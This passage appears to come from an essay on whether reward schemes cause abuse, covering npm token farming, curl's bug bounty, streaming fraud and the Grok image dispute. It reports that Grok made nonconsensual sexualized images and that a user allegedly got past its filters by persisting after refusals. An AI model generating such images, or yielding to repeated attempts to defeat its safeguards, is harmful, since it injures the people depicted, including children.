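Other schemes need no comparison group, because people would have no reason to behave that way without the reward. The best example is tea.xyz, a project that set out to pay the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It launched a test version in early 2024 and distributed its own cryptocurrency tokens according to a score called teaRank. The score works somewhat like Google's original method for ranking web pages. A software package scores highly if many other packages depend on it, and higher still if those packages are important themselves. To register a package, its owner only had to add a small file named tea.yaml to the package's online code repository.

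People found two ways to exploit this. In the first months, strangers sent popular projects hundreds of proposed changes to add a tea.yaml file naming the sender as a maintainer, which volunteers had to read and reject. Tea then tightened its requirements for proving ownership. The other method was to fake popularity. Anyone can publish a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, so a person could upload one package and then thousands of empty ones that claimed to depend on it.

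Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, searched npm for packages that had joined tea, dated from 2024 or later and showed signs of automated creation, such as a set of dependencies that had all appeared within the same four weeks. They found 71,710, about 2% of all npm packages. They inspected 100 of these at random and found none misclassified. Many of the packages contained only boilerplate, and some still included the script that had generated them. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fakes of this kind.

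The tokens were worth nothing at the time because tea was still in its test phase. People were filling npm with junk, hoping the tokens would one day be worth something.

The publishing of such packages continued into late 2025. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports what Amazon's security researchers found between October 24 and November 12 of that year. The packages did nothing useful. They contained tea.yaml files that linked them to cryptocurrency wallets, and automated tools copied and published them repeatedly. Nobody disputes that their purpose was to collect tokens. Another security firm had reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024. The growth from 15,000 to 150,000 may partly reflect better searching, since the three groups of researchers used different methods, and Amazon has a scanning product to sell.

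Without tea, the people behind the packages would have had no reason to fill npm with packages that depended on one another. Defenders of the user's responsibility could reply that these people were professional token farmers who would otherwise have been exploiting some other cryptocurrency project. That may be true, but the people who run and use npm, who had no part in tea's scheme, would still have been spared the wasted storage and the search results cluttered with junk.

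The size of the reward doesn't explain the abuse. The tea scheme paid in worthless tokens, yet it drew tens of thousands of fakes because anyone could enter and software did the scoring. Swierzy and colleagues compared it with the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government program that had €17 million for open-source projects in 2024. The fund's staff and outside experts spend up to six months examining an application, and it pays as the work reaches agreed milestones. Swierzy and colleagues judged that a fraudulent application was unlikely to survive this process, though they reasoned from the fund's procedures and did not count attempted frauds.

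Few abusive acts are as closely tied to a reward as an empty package with a wallet address in it. Someone who fakes a picture of a newsreader may want the money, but may also enjoy humiliating her or want to show off. When an act could have several motives, it is harder to tell from the act alone whether the reward caused it, so it is more important to know what happened when the reward changed.

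### Curl after the money stopped

Curl's bug bounty is one of the few cases in which an operator removed the reward and kept publishing figures. The program began in April 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine security problems by July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg had considered it a success until then. But by then about 20% of the 2025 reports were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, down from roughly 15% in 2024.

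The same offer had run for most of those years without a flood of junk reports, until AI cut the effort that a report took. The flood depended on both the bounty and AI, so it makes little sense to single out either as the cause, but the project controlled only the bounty.

Stenberg tried several other measures before ending curl's bug bounty. According to LWN's coverage of one of his talks, curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026. In its new notice to researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed the "too strong incentives" of a bounty for reports of invented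 flaws.

Ending the rewards seemed to work at first. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the rewards ended, and he wondered whether some senders had not found the new place to report. GitHub's system proved awkward for other reasons, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

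The junk reports did not come back, but the number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level of about 15% to 16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, Stenberg counted more than one report a day. The project was finding roughly one real vulnerability a week in the spring of 2026, compared with about one every ten weeks in early 2025, when it received two reports a week.

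The share of genuine reports tripled within three months of the reward's removal. This is some evidence that the reward caused the junk reports, but several other things had also changed, and each could explain part of the improvement.

Stenberg credits better AI for the improvement in reports. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to improve them, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance, and several people often submit detailed accounts of the same flaw, which suggests that they are using similar tools. When he informally asked other developers whether they had noticed the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects said they had, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Wireshark. Curl's decision about its own rewards cannot explain the improvement in those projects.

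But better AI does not explain everything. Google's open-source bounty was still paying in 2026, when the same tools were available to everyone, and Google suspended it because most of the automated submissions were invalid. This is what we would expect if rewards attract people who are only guessing. Someone with a weak tool and no understanding of the code might spend ten cents for a chance at $1,150, but would have little reason to submit a report without the prize. Someone who has found a real flaw would still get credit for finding it and the satisfaction of getting it fixed. The comparison with curl is imperfect, because Google and curl are very different targets and may define a valid report differently. The fund that used to pay curl's rewards stopped for a different reason, which was that good reports had become too numerous to handle.

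The change of platform probably explains only the quiet weeks in February. If the people sending junk reports had just lost track of curl, they should have returned with the other reporters when it went back to HackerOne. They may instead have given up on curl once they heard that it no longer paid, which would be an effect of the reward.

Stenberg noted that curl had become stricter about which flaws it called vulnerabilities. A 15% rate was therefore harder to reach in 2026 than in 2024, and the recovery was probably somewhat better than it looks. About 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk but were worth knowing about.

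The most likely explanation is that better tools produced most of the good reports and ending the rewards kept away many of the bad ones. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because curl stopped paying only weeks before report quality improved almost everywhere.

More people sent reports to curl without a bounty than ever had with one, so the bounty was not what made the workload unbearable. Stenberg described receiving so many reports, most of them good, that he was working longer hours than ever and his wife was worried about him. About two in five reports still identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug. At seven or more reports a week, that is roughly three such reports, more than the total curl was getting each week in early 2025. These are rough figures from different months, and some of those reports will have been honest mistakes, but they still take time to read.

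In July 2026 curl's maintainers refused to accept vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg recalled only one arriving in that time, by email, but he saw little slowdown on the other projects whose security he helps with. Reports resumed afterwards, and curl scheduled fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in its October 14 release, including its first high-severity one in three years. Accepting reports from anyone contributed more to the strain on volunteers than the money did, though the money probably contributed a good deal to people inventing flaws.

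### Experiments with likes and trust

None of these cases involved a controlled change to the reward. Researchers have run controlled experiments on a milder, non-cash reward, the approval of other users on social media. Platforms that pay by the view reward much the same attention with money.

Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, ran six experiments with 951 people on simulated platforms. They suspected that people share falsehoods partly because a false post earns as many likes as a true one. In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 100 posts, half of them false, using "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" buttons. Participants used the trust and distrust buttons more accurately than the like and dislike buttons. The researchers then tested whether people would share more carefully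 if they expected to be judged on trust.

To find out, they had 288 other people decide which of the same posts to share. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see how many users had liked their post, disliked it, trusted it or distrusted it, or to see no reactions. Participants believed the reactions were live, but they came from the first experiment. The researchers measured care as the percentage of true posts a person shared minus the percentage of false ones. Someone who shared 50% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones would score 20 points.

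People who saw trust or distrust reactions scored 18 points on average, compared with 8.5 for those who saw likes or dislikes and 8.4 for those who saw no reactions. In a third experiment, 391 people decided on 40 posts that Republicans and Democrats had trusted to a similar degree. Those who saw both trust and distrust reactions scored 10.1 on average, those who saw both likes and dislikes scored 4.2, and those who saw no reactions scored 0.8. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. People in the trust group also shared more posts overall, so they had not become more careful by sharing less. Both results held up when the researchers repeated the experiments with new participants.

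Because people were assigned to groups at random, the difference between the trust group and the others must come from the reward. Everyone saw the same posts and was equally free to skip them. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of decision-making to the choices and concluded that people in the trust groups gave more weight to evidence pointing toward the accurate choice. They could presumably judge many of the posts all along, and the reward affected whether they did. This counts against the view that designers bear no responsibility for what users freely and knowingly choose.

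The same numbers also weaken the case against the designer. Globig and colleagues say that likes help misinformation spread, but people who saw likes were no less careful than people who saw nothing. In this experiment, the bad behavior was already there without the ordinary reward, so that reward did not create it, though a better reward reduced it. An operator in that position has failed to prevent a harm, which is a weaker charge than having caused it.

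Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments train people to share out of habit, with little thought about whether the content is true. In four studies with 2,476 people, participants decided whether to share 16 headlines. In the first, with 200 participants, people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. The most habitual 15% of participants accounted for 37% of all the false headlines shared. Madrid (2023), in an announcement from the University of Southern California, where the research began, wrote that the study suggests platforms have a larger role than individual users in stopping misinformation.

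The first three studies can't support that conclusion by themselves because they measured the strength of people's habits but did not create them. Likes may have turned ordinary people into careless sharers, or people who were already careless may have spent more time on Facebook. The fourth study randomly assigned people to different kinds of reward training. One group earned rewards for accurate choices over 80 rounds, and the researchers concluded that people can learn sharing habits that take the truth into account.

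*Report #12* (2025), from Transparent Replications, a project that checks recent psychology research, found serious problems in the paper's second study, which claimed that asking people to think about accuracy did not deter habitual sharers. The reviewers found that the data did not support this claim, that nobody had screened the online participants for careless answers, and that the study defined people with "weak" habits by a score below the lowest one possible. They did not think the study was clear enough to be worth repeating. They reviewed the other studies less closely and found many of the same faults in the first and third, but fewer in the one on rewards. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the faults are. The comparisons between strong and weak habits are the least reliable part of the paper, and Globig and colleagues provide stronger evidence that rewards change behavior.

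Both sets of experiments involved a headline and a single session, and participants risked almost nothing by sharing a false one. Making a sexual fake of a real woman is different because many people would refuse whatever the reward, and a few would do it without one. The experiments show that a reward can change the behavior of people who don't care much either way. The proportion of abusers who are like that probably varies with the type of abuse. A contributor who sends in a recipe without testing it seems much more likely to be indifferent than someone who takes a commission to make a fake nude of a stranger.

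### Evidence that would settle it

It would be unethical to pay a random half of a site's members to make sexual fakes and compare them with the other half, but a randomized experiment on bug reports would be fairly easy. HackerOne hosts many programs, and some that are considering ending their rewards could agree to be randomly assigned to stop now or six months later. Both groups would face the same AI tools during those months. If invalid reports fell only in the programs that had stopped paying, the difference would be due to the rewards. The projects would need to set their definition of a vulnerability in advance, which curl did not do.

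For deepfakes, the most useful comparison is with similar sites that have no bounties. Ghosh and colleagues name two, PixAI and TensorArt, where people can share AI-generated content. Researchers could count new models of real people on all three sites before and after Civitai introduced bounties in 2023. The Flux image model would have affected all three, so it would be hard to blame for a rise on Civitai alone. Researchers would also have to track the same victims across sites, because a fall on one site means little if models of the same people appear on another.

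Account histories would help to tell Ana from Carla. Civitai could check whether the people who won deepfake bounties had already uploaded such models for free. If most had, the site was mainly paying people for something they already did. If many made their first one for a paid request, especially a request for someone with no public profile, the bounty is a much better explanation for the abuse. The records would overstate the number of beginners, because some people will have made fakes in private before.

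An operator can also vary the size of the reward. If it raises payments from two dollars to four and then lowers them again, it can see whether bad entries rise and fall with the payments while good ones stay about the same. The cooking company could try this in a month, with an extra tester to catch bad recipes before anyone cooks them.

Operators hold most of these records and have little reason to publish them, since the records could show that the operators' own rewards caused the abuse. An injured person who sues can ask an American court to order a company to hand over the relevant records, so lawsuits like the Maynards' against Snap may produce better evidence than outside researchers have been able to collect.

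## Whether a safer reward scheme was possible and what it would cost

Even if an operator's records show that its reward caused abuse, the operator can argue that any alternative scheme would have been worse. A court applying the Restatement's test would then compare the existing terms with safer ones, including the burden the change would place on honest participants. Abuse is profitable when pR > c + qF, where p is the chance that a bogus entry succeeds, R is the reward, c is the sender's cost, and q and F are the chance and size of a penalty. A remedy therefore has to lower p or R, or raise c, q or F.

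### Paying only for verified results

Better checks lower p. A software project could ask for a short program that triggers the reported flaw and run it on an isolated machine before any volunteer reads the report. Reports of invented flaws would nearly always fail this test. Tired human reviewers probably can't keep the success rate of such reports below one in 11,500, but an automatic test might. Below that rate, sending curl reports that cost ten cents each would lose money on average.

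Requiring a demonstration disadvantages people who have found a real flaw but cannot easily demonstrate it. Some flaws appear only on unusual hardware, and writing the demonstration can take longer than finding the problem. Checks by human experts cost even more. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund takes up to six months over an application and pays by milestone, which is sensible for funding a year's work but impractical for buying a two-dollar recipe.

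### Asking for a deposit

A deposit is a penalty that the operator collects in advance, so it works even on a sender nobody can find. Suppose a project returns the deposit for a valid report and otherwise keeps it. In the curl example, the sender gains an average of $5.65 per bogus report and would lose the deposit 199 times in 200. The smallest deposit that removes the gain is therefore 5.65 ÷ 0.995, or about $5.68. A penalty imposed afterward on only one bogus report in a hundred would have to be $565.

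Honest reporters would lose little money. Even someone whose reports are valid only one time in twenty would, on average, forfeit about $5.40 and earn $57.50 per report.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, decided against charging a refundable fee to submit reports. In his July 2025 post on junk reports, he accepted that a fee would probably slow the senders down, but he thought it hostile for an open-source project that wants to be as open and available as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such fees, and he considered managing money painful.

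These are good reasons for a volunteer project, which would have to hold strangers' money and argue with them about refunds, but they are weaker for a company that already pays its contributors. The cooking company could withhold the first few payments as a deposit, without asking anyone for a card number.

A deposit deters bogus entries only if somebody reviews them, so it would do nothing on an unreviewed image board. The right amount also depends on how often bogus entries succeed. If better AI raised the success rate from one in two hundred to one in twenty, the deposit would have to rise to about $60, which would put off many students and hobbyists.

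### Checking identity

Identity checks raise c because a banned sender needs a new identity, not just a new email address, to return. They also make it possible to collect a penalty. They would have helped curl, whose banned users came back the next day under new names.

Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, reports that since August artists can declare that their Spotify profile is AI-generated, and that Spotify now looks for realistic fake identities whose owners have not declared them. It does not recommend songs from these "AI Personas" unless a listener asks for them. Artists who think Spotify has mislabeled them can appeal.

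Identity checks most hurt people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an engineer who wants to report a security flaw in an employer's software without being fired. They can also exclude people who lack the right documents. Knowing who people are does not always prevent cheating, either. Wells Fargo knew the name of everyone who cheated, and the music industry knew the name of the man behind its best-documented case of AI-assisted fraud.

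### Holding and capping payments

Music services pay almost anyone who uploads a song that people play. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, ten times as much as in 2014, and admits that such large payouts attract "bad actors". According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the services generally divide a limited pool of money among all plays, so a fake play takes money from other musicians. If a pool of $1 million covers 100 million real plays, each play earns a cent. With five million fake plays added, the faker collects about $47,600 while the service still pays out $1 million. The service is responsible for preventing fraud but the musicians bear the loss, which is the arrangement Anderson warned about.

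Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took just over $8 million from such pools. Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. Because a service would notice too many plays of one song, he used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and spread the plays among them, according to The Washington Times (2026). People were faking plays before they used AI songs to hide them. In 2024 a Danish court imprisoned a man who had used bots on just 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed 8m*.

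Holding each payment for some months lowers p by giving the operator time to find the fraud, but only if somebody acts on the findings. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a distributor flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to pull his releases, yet royalties reached him for six more years. A one-year hold would not have stopped him if the companies had released the money at the end of it. It would also have made honest musicians wait a year to be paid.

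A cap on plays per account would have hurt Smith much more. According to the 2024 indictment, he emailed himself a breakdown of the scheme in October 2017 that listed 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day at half a cent per play, for a total of $99,216 a month. At that rate, each account starts a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. If the services had counted only 1,000 plays per account per month, the same accounts would have earned $5,200, or $5 each, which is less than an individual subscription costs. The cap limits R for each account, so the price of the account starts to matter. The cost to honest people is modest. Someone who listens for three hours a day plays about 1,500 songs a month, and a third of those plays would earn the musicians nothing.

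Since 2024, Spotify has instead paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, a change it justified as a way to curb manipulation, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*. The minimum stops fraudsters from profiting from very few plays on each of many songs, but 1,000 plays per song still looks ordinary, and a bot can supply them in two days. It also denies payment to a beginner whose song gets 900 real plays in a year.

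Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department calls this its first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud. Smith must also forfeit $8 million. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years in prison, and Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that the industry wants stronger deterrents. A longer sentence would raise F but not q, which the companies that saw the warning signs could have raised years earlier.

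### Excluding a category

An operator can also set R to zero for entries that are especially likely to do harm. The cooking company could stop paying for canning recipes but keep buying soup recipes. It would lose some good recipes from experienced canners, but the change wouldn't affect its other contributors.

Music services have tried to limit AI-made tracks, some more strictly than others. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) quotes Bandcamp's ban on music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Tidal still carries such music but has stopped paying royalties on tracks that are entirely AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. Deezer labels the tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and refuses to pay for plays it judges fake, whether a person or AI made the song.

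Deezer publishes the most figures. It received about 10,000 wholly AI-made tracks a day in January 2025, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. By June 2026 it received almost 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Uploads rose even though Deezer refused to pay for fake plays, probably in part because distributors send the same track to many services at once, so a rule at Deezer barely changes what an uploader can expect to earn in total.

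The measures may have worked better on listening than on uploads. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays on the service and attributes this to their absence from recommendations. In January, when uploads were a third lower, Deezer (2026) put the share at up to 3%. The range is too wide to rule out a real change, and there is no version of Deezer without the measures to compare against.

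In 2025, up to 85% of plays of AI tracks were fake, depending on the month, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalog. Most of the fake plays must still have been of other music. Even if AI tracks had made up 3% of plays all year and 85% of those had been fake, those fake plays would be about 2.6% of all plays, or a third of the 8%. A rule against AI music would not stop the other two-thirds. It would also take money from musicians whose AI tracks have real listeners and give dishonest uploaders a reason to disguise how they made a song.

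Deezer reports that its detector misses about two AI tracks in a thousand and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in ten thousand. At the June rate, that would mean up to 180 missed tracks and fewer than nine wrongly flagged tracks a day. Deezer sells the detector, so it has an interest in these numbers. They also apply only to wholly AI-made tracks, and many tracks are not wholly AI-made. Spotify's Sam Duboff says the boundary is getting harder to draw, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026).

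In July Deezer went further and announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

Spotify mostly targets conduct, such as mass uploads, duplicates and tracks that last just over the 30 seconds needed to earn a royalty. It announced a filter for these in September 2025 and promised to introduce it slowly to avoid penalizing the wrong people. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify has since dropped more than 50 million tracks from recommendations and removed more than 75 million altogether. Spotify had already given the 75 million figure when it announced the filter, so the total is little evidence of what the filter added. Counts of removed tracks also can't show how many fake plays still earn money.

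YouTube, which shares advertising money with creators, has a similar rule. In July 2025 it renamed the content it won't pay for from "repetitious" to "inauthentic" and made clear that this includes mass-produced videos. Creators can still use AI, but a channel that breaks the rule can lose payment for all its videos. YouTube called the change a clarification of a long-standing policy, so its effect is hard to isolate.

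### Penalties for hiding the use of AI

In March 2026, days after the first American and Israeli airstrikes of the war on Iran, X, formerly Twitter, announced that anyone who posted AI-made war videos without saying so would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days. Repeat offenders would be permanently removed from the revenue-sharing program. The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026) says X would find offenders through hidden data in AI-made files and through Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called it "trivial" to make misleading videos with current tools, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage*.

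The penalty grows with the offender's income from X. A creator who makes $5,000 a month there risks $15,000, while someone who opened an account the week the war began risks almost nothing. The penalty doesn't affect people who post fakes as propaganda and earn nothing from X. A week later, fakes showing captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still spreading, according to *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether more would have spread without the rule.

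Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the choice such creators face. Viewers value a video less when it carries an AI label. A creator who hides the AI avoids that loss but risks being caught, which brings a penalty and a further loss of trust. Roughly, hiding is profitable when the loss from a label is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught. If a label would take $30 off a video's earnings and the platform catches 60% of offenders, getting caught has to cost more than $50 to deter hiding.

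One study finds that compulsory labels benefit the platform most when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheaper to make than human work. When AI is weak, the rule mostly discourages its use without improving what people see. When AI is very good, the rule discourages good work. Creators as a group are worse off with the rule, even when the platform gains.

The label reduces earnings far more for war footage, since hardly anyone would share a missile strike marked as invented. Creators therefore have the strongest reason to hide their use of AI where the deception does the most harm, and a platform would need either a heavy penalty or very good detection to deter them. The model also leaves out people who are neither creators nor viewers, such as a family that flees because of a faked attack.

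### Paying less, or nothing

Withdrawing a reward removes the incentive for everyone, including people who use it as intended. After Curl ended its bug bounty, invalid reports became a smaller share of the total, though better AI tools explain part of that change. Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people but barely enforced the ban.

The obvious cost of a safer scheme is that honest people lose their pay, but *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows that paying less can sometimes get better work even from honest people. In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and tires according to the total. The employer pays α₁ per unit of effort on the first task and α₂ per unit on the second. If α₁ is higher, the worker gains by moving all effort to the first task, and will work on both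 only if the rates are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any positive α₁ draws all effort away from it.

In the cooking app, the two tasks are producing recipes and testing them. The company can count recipes but cannot see testing, so its two-dollar payment gives even well-meaning contributors a reason to stop testing. Holmström and Milgrom used the example of teachers. If schools pay them by test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

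If the neglected task is important enough, the best α₁ in this model is zero, so the employer pays a fixed wage and relies on the effort people will make anyway. This works only if people will do some work without a bonus. Keen home cooks and many people who report security flaws will, but people who clean up data for a living are much less likely to. If all the participants would leave without the money, the operator has to find a way to measure the second task instead. Payment per view has the same weakness, since views measure attention and not truth. In Globig and colleagues' experiments, people shared more carefully when they were shown whether others trusted their posts, which suggests that a platform could measure some of what views leave out.

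In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) proposes changing how creators are paid, without trying to detect AI. In the paper's model, a creator can make a piece by hand at a cost or take, for free, whatever an AI model produces. A piece earns in proportion to (a/s)^α, where a is the demand for its type, s is the supply and α is between 0 and 1. With α at one half, a piece earns 2 if demand for its type is four times supply, and one half if supply is four times demand. AI output floods some types and leaves others short, which the platform can see without knowing who used AI. In the model, the platform raises its own profit by giving some creators part of its revenue as extra pay, which encourages more high-value work by hand.

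Both models assume that each creator makes one item and that the audience is real, but Smith made hundreds of thousands of songs and supplied the listeners himself.

### What openness is worth

Some abuse may be worth accepting to keep a reward scheme open to strangers. A person with no degree, employer or reputation can find a serious flaw, and an open scheme lets them be paid without saying who they are. If only established people could be paid, unknown people would rarely report what they find. Anonymity also protects people who would get into trouble for coming forward, and an open offer is cheap to run compared with hiring staff or judging applications.

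The cost depends on how much work it takes to check reports. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report to curl took three or four people at least half an hour each. At $60 an hour, three people cost $90 per report. When one report in twenty was genuine, curl's volunteers gave about $1,800 worth of time for each real flaw, more than the average reward. That may well be worthwhile for curl's many users, but the volunteers bore the cost. A fund that can afford the rewards could also pay for some of the work of checking reports.

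The case for an open scheme is much weaker when the harm falls on someone outside it. The image board's openness gives a beginner the chance to earn fifty dollars, which can justify wasting some of the company's own reviewers' time. It can't justify the fake image, because the newsreader gains nothing from the scheme.

Operators can also let anyone join and have contributors earn better terms. A newcomer to the cooking app might submit up to two recipes a week and wait a month for payment, while a contributor with ten safe recipes gets paid the same day. This is slower for honest newcomers but doesn't exclude them. Abusers would respond by building up accounts or buying old ones, and both cost money, so c would rise.

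### Trials that could settle the balance

Operators mostly count the abuse they stop and seldom the honest people they deter, so a trial has to measure both. HackerOne could randomly assign new accounts a deposit of $0, $6 or $60, then compare how many bogus and valid reports each group sends. Suppose 5% of newcomers would send a valid report without a deposit. The trial would need about 6,700 newcomers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 4%. Curl alone, with about one report a day, would take more than thirty years to recruit two such groups.

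A music distributor could run a similar trial with payment delays, holding new uploaders' first royalties for either one month or six. It would record how much fraud it found before paying and how many uploaders with real listeners left for a competitor. It would have to agree in advance to withhold any royalties it found to be fraudulent, or the trial would repeat what happened with Smith.

X could use records it already has to help judge whether its rule worked. It announced the rule only days into the war, so there is little earlier data for comparison. But the rule threatens only accounts in the revenue program, so X could count unlabeled AI war videos each week from those accounts and from unpaid accounts of similar size. If the paid accounts cut back faster, the threat to their income was probably the reason.

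## The Grok dispute: whether the maker or the user answers for what a model produces

X penalizes the people who post unlabeled war videos. X has also been at the center of a dispute over sexual pictures that its own chatbot, Grok, made at users' request and posted publicly. The dispute is about whether a company bears more responsibility when its own model carries out the abusive request. Grok's developer, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXSI. Nobody paid the users, so this was not a bounty like those on Civitai.

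### What happened on X

Grok joined X in December 2024. Premium subscribers could tag it under a post, ask it to edit a picture and have the result appear publicly as a reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Plaintiffs suing xAI say users soon began asking it to undress people. A year later X opened image generation to everyone, and on December 29, 2025, xAI switched on a one-click editing feature, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*.

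Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* recounts that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, believes the trend that followed began with adult performers asking Grok for sexual pictures of themselves. Other users then asked for similar pictures of people who had not consented. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, joined in by reposting edited pictures of Bill Gates and himself in bikinis.

The best-known measure of the trend comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British watchdog group. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days and found that about 65% were sexualized, which scales up to roughly 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The group also estimated that about 23,000 images, or half a percent of the total, appeared to show children. That estimate must rest on about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could move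 it by about 4,500 either way. The 3 million estimate is much less affected by chance but depends on what the group counted as sexualized. Some of those images will also have shown performers who had asked for them.

The New York Times reported that at least 41% of 4.4 million images over nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, as the North Carolina Department of Justice noted. The two counts cover different periods and categories, but both are in the millions.

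On January 8 xAI limited the feature on X to paying users. In mid-January it announced that it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". In early February Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users warned that the people shown had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

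### xAI's case against the user

Musk set out the company's view on January 14. He argued that Grok refuses illegal requests and acts only on users' prompts, so anyone who makes illegal material with it should face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. He said the company would fix the bug if a hostile prompt produced something unexpected. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

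Six months later xAI took this argument to court. On July 14 it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, by persisting after its filters rejected his requests. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of the platform. It also relies on a clause in its terms of service in which users agree to cover its costs from claims over their use.

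In the same complaint, xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. It credited the reports with at least 244 arrests. That is about one for every 300 reports, although several reports may concern the same person and more arrests may follow. In Shavell's terms, most people who try this still face a small chance of punishment.

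The figures show that xAI enforces its rules, but they don't measure the quality of its reports. In an amended complaint of July 7, one woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a childhood photograph of her. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single report containing only the original photograph, then did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the data that would have helped identify him. These allegations remain unproven.

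The argument from choice is very strong against a man who behaved as xAI alleges, knowingly working to get past a refusal. The R Street Institute had this kind of conduct in mind when it asked courts to consider a user's deliberate efforts to defeat safeguards. The January trend was different. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff as a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. By the next day, Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. Nobody in her case alleges that a user had to get around a safeguard.

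xAI's account of its filters also works against it. If the filters' refusals count as the company's own responsible conduct, it is hard to see why the pictures Grok agreed to make should count as the user's conduct alone.

The repayment clause does not help victims, who never agreed to it, and it recovers money only if the user has some. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) makes a broader criticism. Its writer has long held that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but objects to a company blaming one user for a use that its chief executive had promoted and its product had made easy.

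### The difference between hosting a picture and making it

The hypothetical image board can help distinguish the ways a company may be involved. Suppose a member fakes a picture of the newsreader on a home computer and uploads it. The company is hosting a picture someone else made, and in the United States Section 230 would probably block a claim that treats the company as the publisher.

Now suppose the company puts an image model on the page. The member types one sentence that sets the victim and the idea, and the model supplies the body, the lighting and everything else that makes the fake convincing. Finally, suppose the model posts the picture from an account the company controls. The company's system has then both made and published the picture, and the member has contributed a request.

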